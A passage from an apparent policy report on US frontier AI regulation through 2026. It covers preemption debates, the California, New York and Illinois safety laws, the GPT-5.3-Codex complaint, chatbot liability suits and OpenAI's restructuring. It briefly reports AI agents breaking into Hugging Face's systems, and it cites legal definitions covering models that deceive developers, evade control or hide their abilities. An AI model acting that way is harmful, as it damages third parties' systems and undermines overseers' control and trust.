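On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version, but she had not yet released the full text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the new version would set a federal floor, so more protective state laws would survive. This would largely answer Carson's complaint that the earlier draft set a ceiling.

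### The arguments over a single national rule

Supporters of preemption usually start with cost. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. Those laws also cover very different subjects, including deepfake scams and hiring discrimination.

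The cost argument is weak for frontier safety rules. Few startups will train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. A company that complies in one state has already done most of the work needed to comply in the others. The argument is stronger against laws such as California's training data rule, which has no size threshold.

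The interstate commerce argument is stronger. A developer releases the same model nationwide, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. But this is true of many products, and courts usually tolerate it where Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The task force would have to explain why courts should treat state AI laws differently. Congress could override those laws by passing a preemption statute, which is why the administration wants one.

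Trump's warning about China depends on state laws slowing American developers enough to matter. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and American models were still ahead at the end of the year. This suggests that the laws Trump wants to remove won't decide the race, though it doesn't prove that stricter laws would be harmless, since the existing ones mostly require paperwork.

Bullock's argument about competence is the best reason for a federal law. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He fears that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. In California, xAI complies with the disclosure requirements by publishing a bare-bones framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department has more staff and experience for this kind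 of work, and it could set minimum standards under either federal bill.

All this supports a strong federal law, but not necessarily the removal of state laws. The usual reply is that Republicans and the industry will not accept federal rules unless they get preemption in return. That may well be true, which makes the terms of the trade crucial.

Opponents worry chiefly about timing. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules at once and put nothing in their place. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the three years of preemption would have begun on enactment, but developers would have had up to a year to retain an auditor. The Commerce Department would also have had to write rules under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. If he delayed, the country might have gone much of the three years with neither state frontier laws nor working federal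 audits. The draft's supporters could answer that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so a passive federal government would not be what Trahan's staff called "a single point of failure". The attorneys general could have enforced the duties written into the act, such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents, without waiting for Lutnick. But the licensing of auditors and any minimum standards for the frameworks would still have depended on Commerce.

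States have passed frontier laws much faster than Congress, and they may want stricter ones as models improve. A broad preemption in 2026 would have blocked those later laws and fixed the rules at what was politically possible that year. The three-year limit reduces this problem, although AI can change a lot in three years.

A simple way to meet much of the timing objection is to let each state law lapse only when the federal duty replacing it takes effect. With that change, and with preemption as narrow as in the FRONTIER Act, the trade looks good for safety, because federal officials would gain the power to stop a model while states would give up rules that mostly require disclosure. The moratorium and the executive order offered nothing comparable.

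### Prospects for 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). A moratorium like the 2025 one is therefore very unlikely to pass. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers.

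Some Democrats want to go well beyond audits. In a letter of November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that he expects the next majority leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day, possibly create a special committee on AI, and consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human direction (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Such a ban would constrain frontier developers far more than any state law does. Hickenlooper does not explain in the letter how the government would enforce it.

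Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass one and at least 11 to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a chance for light regulation that both parties can accept. Republican voters may be more receptive to regulation than their president. An Annenberg survey that Hendrix cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* found that 53% of Republican voters thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

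Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump has asked Congress for a single national standard since 2025, and Democrats want enforceable duties for developers, so each side has something to offer. Trahan's bill makes a deal harder because it sets a federal floor and lets states keep more protective laws. This makes the bill easier for Democrats to support, but companies would lose the main benefit of a deal, which was avoiding stricter state rules. Deciding which state laws count as more protective would also probably take years of litigation.

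## California's frontier AI law and those that followed

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill in August 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have given the state far more power over developers than any of the frontier AI laws that Congress later tried to override. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred release if there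 was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation caused death, damage or an imminent danger to the public, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Developers would have owed a duty of reasonable care, so a court could have found their precautions too weak even if they had followed their own plans.

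Newsom objected that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was being used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Eight of California's members of Congress had also opposed the bill, an unusual intervention in state politics, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

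Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom evidently accepted size as a test for some kinds of rules. But SB 53 places a lighter burden on developers, because it leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the penalties tied to training costs. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener, who wrote both bills, has since called choosing the narrower one a mistake.

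### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the text). It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Most of the act's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded startup with little revenue would therefore be exempt from most of these duties, even if its model were highly capable.

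The act concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

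A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.
- publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
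- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but their transparency reports need only basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses.

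The summaries about internal use are an important addition, because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. But only the state sees them, because the act exempts both these summaries and incident reports from California's public records law. The public will get only an anonymized annual summary of incidents, starting in 2027.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Without an injury or a catastrophe, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the state said the event fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho.

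Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the act, depending on severity. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalties. The act also protects some employees who report dangers, but it gives no official the power to delay a training run or stop a release.

### Developers write the standard

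SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to each topic, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company must explain how it uses outside testers and later report how far they took part, but it could apparently comply by saying that it seldom uses them. The company must then follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not.

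A framework can also contain exceptions. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague promises, because it is easier to prove that the company broke a specific one.

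There is still a serious case for letting developers design the precautions first. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, points out that legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed (Ziosi et al., 2026). Developers have much of the expertise, so the act lets them design the precautions but requires them to disclose evidence, which the state can use to check their claims and write better rules later.

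Verification is the weak part of California's approach. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state is currently better able to determine whether a company kept its commitments than whether doing so improved safety.

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations, and AB 1405, which requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting certain audits from that date. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 53 as enacted doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, so a registry would do little for frontier safety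 without a further law. Newsom also ordered state agencies that month to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

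The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes them to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. As with SB 1047 in California, legislators had voted for a rule that could have kept a model off the market, and the governor removed that provision, the strongest in the bill.

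New York went further than California in one respect. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office might use this power to set the kind of minimum that SB 53 lacks, although a company would probably challenge any rule that went much beyond the statute.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies the law's main addition as an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. The audit makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own safety framework. But *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* (Particle News) describes the auditors as checking whether developers meet their own safety commitments,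 so a company with a weak framework can pass. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Daily Herald reported that amendments responding to Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others clarified who could serve as an auditor and how to protect proprietary information.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Two tiers of frontier developers; main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, in a law modeled on California's and New York's |
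| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, with notice to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation (but see below) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
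| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties on January 1, 2028 |

The New York penalty is uncertain. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but Governor Hochul's office announced fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations when she signed the original bill. The Illinois figures and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

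Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models in all three states. By 2028 that standard will include an annual audit and a 72-hour deadline for reporting most incidents, unless Congress preempts the laws.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That rating meant OpenAI thought the model could facilitate significant cyberattacks.

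OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

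The critics disputed both parts of that answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

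OpenAI's original meaning is hard to establish, but the timing of its explanation counts against the company. If it knew its framework was unclear, it could have published a corrected version before the release instead of explaining its interpretation on the day. The act excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so an honest misunderstanding might not have been a defense.

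The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public charge or penalty had followed by early December 2026, and there is no sign that OpenAI withdrew the model or added the disputed safeguards because of the complaint. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office investigated and concluded that OpenAI was right or never looked into the matter.

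The complaint would have been easy to dismiss before 2026, when the framework was a voluntary commitment. Under SB 53, the Midas Project could cite a specific law, and OpenAI had to defend its release as lawful. But the dispute was over a framework OpenAI had written, and the company relied on tests it had chosen. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that the act requires little more of developers than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

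### What developers published before and after January 2026

Most leading companies had safety frameworks long before the law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. In SB 53, California's legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

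Companies were less reliable about reports on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. Since January 2026, California law has prohibited large developers from releasing a new frontier model before publishing a report on it.

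Google and xAI had improved before SB 53 took effect, so the law may not have ended these delays. Both companies published reports alongside the new models they released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Newsom had signed SB 53 by then, so they may have been preparing for it. But they had also faced months of criticism for their earlier delays, and European rules were already in force.

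In response to SB 53, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. The new framework was written for the attorney general to enforce, which is a real change in what the company disclosed. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder to enforce under the act. By contrast, xAI's bare-bones framework suggests that the act has done little to raise the standards of a company that wants to do the minimum.

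These examples concern disclosure. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a training run, postponed a release or added a safeguard because of SB 53, though such a decision could easily stay private. Since January 2026, a company's lawyers have had a new reason to object to a release that departs from its framework.

### The effect of European law

The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on August 2, 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

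The EU also issued a code of practice that explains how to comply with its AI Act. Signatories have to write a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk, much as in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

European regulators have stronger powers than any American state. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. The EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

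In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The final act lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but has no similar provision for European rules.

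California's main addition was a broader duty to publish. Under the EU code, companies give their frameworks and model reports to regulators and must publish summaries only where this is necessary to manage the risks. SB 53 requires publication in every case, with redactions allowed for trade secrets and security. Californians' legal right to see a risk summary by release day therefore probably comes from their own legislature. The testing behind that summary has more to do with the companies' earlier practice and with Europe, since SB 53 does not specify which tests a developer must run.

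### Penalties and enforcement

There is no public record of a penalty under any of the three laws. New York and Illinois could not have imposed one in 2026, because their laws had not yet taken effect. California's attorney general could have sued from January.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, but he relied on older laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Yet one of the allegations, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, resembles the kind of violation SB 53 was meant to punish.

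The older laws offer a stronger remedy than SB 53, which provides for capped penalties when a developer breaks the law's disclosure rules or its own framework. Bonta also wants a court order to make OpenAI stop its risky activities, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). If he gets one, a general public nuisance law will have constrained a frontier developer more than the law California wrote for that purpose.

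SB 53 may still have deterred violations, in which case the lack of fines would be good news. But OpenAI's conduct suggests that the law required too little of companies to test whether it deterred them. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026). It also backed the two auditing bills that Newsom signed in September, and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

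## Lawsuits, court orders and OpenAI's restructuring

Others besides Bonta have used old laws against frontier developers. Families have sued chatbot makers over defective products, authors have sued Anthropic over pirated books, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware used charity law to change OpenAI's restructuring plans. Developers also bring lawsuits, as Anthropic did against the federal government, but they are more often defendants.

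### Chatbots as defective products

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, the founders' former employer. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where users talk with chatbots that play characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after becoming attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies isn't a frontier developer, but Google is, and the same legal theories could apply to any company that offers a chatbot to the public.

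Garcia relied largely on product liability, under which even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product. The defect can be in the design or in a failure to warn of a danger. Garcia alleged design defects such as missing age checks, and said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known how dangerous it was.

The defendants mainly invoked free speech. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims like Garcia's over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led minors to suicide. It added that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech. The defendants also denied that the app was a product.

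Section 230 often gives internet companies another defense, but it covers only other people's content, as a California court explained in a social media case, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so Section 230 is a weak defense for chatbots. Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, reported that a California judge had again rejected the defense for social media companies and sent three cases about harm to young users to trial.

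On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. She had to treat the allegations as true at that stage (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025), so she did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Courthouse News quoted her as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". That answer held "at least for now", according to *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025).

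Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

Conway also kept Google in the case. In 2021 Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the two engineers who later left to found Character Technologies, citing its safety and fairness policies. Its employees had also warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. Google later supplied the startup with computing power, and in 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal and hired the founders back. Conway thought the 2021 warnings made it plausible that Google knew the product was defective. Google's caution had delayed the technology by about a year, until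 a startup without the same policies released it.

In a post on his law blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman called the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He thinks words strung together are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is. He also considers the line between an app's defects and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that if a company that supplies a model is strictly liable for other companies' apps, it may stop supplying those companies.

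Goldman is probably right that chatbot output is speech, but that would not decide the case, because the law punishes some speech, including fraud. The line between design and content is also clearer for some features than for others. For example, a judge can ask whether an app should check its users' ages without evaluating any conversations. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites a month after Goldman wrote that the First Amendment rules out mandatory age checks online.

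No higher court will resolve these questions in Garcia's case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the lawsuit but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Google and both founders were parties to the agreement (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies also settled cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*), so other developers cannot tell how much the claims were worth.

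### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. It alleges that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, one explanation is that AI companies already faced lawsuits from copyright owners but not from bereaved families.

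OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to ThePrint.

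These families will probably find causation hardest to prove, because suicide usually has several causes. The hundred referrals could help either side, because they suggest that OpenAI had built safeguards but also that ChatGPT could detect the danger repeatedly without ending the conversation.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February 2026 order that put twelve cases under one judge. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among them. By December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that the strict rules for products do not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service, but that question was still open.

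Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. Seven families sued in April 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the police to the suspect. Thirty more people who were present sued in September (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These cases matter more for catastrophic risk than Raine does. If courts decide that a developer owes a duty to strangers whom its users might attack, the same duty could apply when a user seeks help with a biological weapon.

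State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured person to hire a lawyer. On October 14, 2026, eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. The states cite, among other things, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Suits like these make it legally riskier to break a voluntary commitment, though cautious lawyers might advise the company to make fewer commitments in response.

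### What companies changed after families sued

Character Technologies announced new safety measures for children on the day Garcia sued, as Payne noted. A year later it barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It then introduced parental controls and alerts for parents when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress.

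The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the companies, and barring minors must have been costly for an app popular with teenagers. But the companies were also under other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and legislators in Congress and California were working on bills. It is hard to say how much the courts contributed, but some American institution almost certainly changed what these companies offered to children.

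The changes concerned how a finished product treats vulnerable users. None is known to have altered how a developer trains its most capable models or tests them for catastrophic risks.

### Pirated books and the $1.5 billion settlement

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train its models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

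In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on three things Anthropic had done with the books. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Alsup ruled that training was fair use because it was highly "transformative". The models learned from the books to produce new text, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. He ruled that scanning the printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for them and was only replacing paper with a digital file.

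Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated books. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent central library, including books it might never use for training. He considered this a separate use that substituted directly for buying the books, and he reasoned that a later lawful use could not excuse it.

Anthropic had therefore won on the question that mattered most for its business, but it still faced a trial over the library. Alsup allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners. The law sets damages from $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for willful infringement. Damages for the roughly 480,000 works eventually covered could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion, and an award near the top of that range could have destroyed the company.

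In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain any model, and it did not get permission to use the authors' books in future.

The settlement was slightly larger than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, $1.4 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune, so the same sum would have equaled about eight days' revenue. The settlement is still 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's frontier AI law.

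Unlike bereaved families, copyright owners can collect a fixed sum without proving how much they lost, and they can combine hundreds of thousands of nearly identical claims. American courts have so far made the damages for downloading a pirated book much clearer than those for releasing an unsafe chatbot. The case gave developers a strong reason to buy their training data but hardly any reason to make their models safer.

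### How charity law reached OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which controlled the commercial business it later created. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn that business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would keep shares but give up control.

A charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. Delaware's attorney general had jurisdiction because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI was based and held charitable assets there. Either could have asked a court to block the restructuring as a misuse of charitable assets. A long legal battle would also have put at risk investments that depended on the restructuring.

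In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said its nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring that October in return for 20 concessions, which California recorded in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. This is one of the clearest constraints on any frontier developer, because OpenAI abandoned a plan it had publicly announced under the threat of legal action.

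The most important concession is that, on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors of a PBC normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can also require precautions and halt the release of a model.

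It is uncertain how much the committee's powers added. OpenAI had said in 2024 that the committee could delay releases, so the agreements partly preserved an existing arrangement. But OpenAI can no longer abolish that arrangement at will, as it would have been tempted to do once it had shareholders to satisfy.

### What critics found a year later

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers that had criticized the restructuring from the start, published a detailed account of OpenAI's compliance. The lawyers come from Encode and from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Their findings on the concessions most relevant to safety were mixed:

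| Concession | Critics' finding in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | In the company's charter, but possibly not followed in practice |
| The safety committee can require precautions and halt releases | Met |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Possibly not met, with no known staff dedicated to oversight |
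| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Not yet met, with the deadline in late October |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | First report not yet published |
| The company continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Partly met |

The critics could confirm compliance with only five of the 20 concessions. They presumed it for eight more, often because there was no public sign of a breach. These counts reflect how little OpenAI discloses more than how well it complies. For example, the contract that gives the safety committee its powers is not public, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security".

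The critics who say directors may have neglected the mission rely mainly on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had missed or misread several earlier warnings. The incident does not prove that the directors put profit first, because people who care only about safety can also make mistakes. Outsiders also don't know whether the committee heard about the warnings.

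The criticism of the nonprofit's capacity is more convincing. The committee consists of part-time directors. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so almost everyone overseeing the company also helped run it. The two directors who joined in 2026 sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The committee can stop a release if somebody brings it a problem, but it is poorly equipped to find problems itself.

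Not For Private Gain also criticized a second safety framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. The new framework is weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. It only allows for input from outside testers, while the older one calls for working with them, and it largely covers models released to customers, not those OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI kept the older framework but had not updated it since before the restructuring.

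The attorneys general could in principle enforce the agreements, and they have a right to regular meetings and to outside experts at the nonprofit's expense. Nothing about the meetings is public, and Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI was based on other laws.

Charity law applies to OpenAI only because it began as a charity. Google and Anthropic did not, so no attorney general could have demanded the same concessions from them. Founders can avoid this kind of oversight by starting an ordinary company.

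### Musk's case and what the trial revealed

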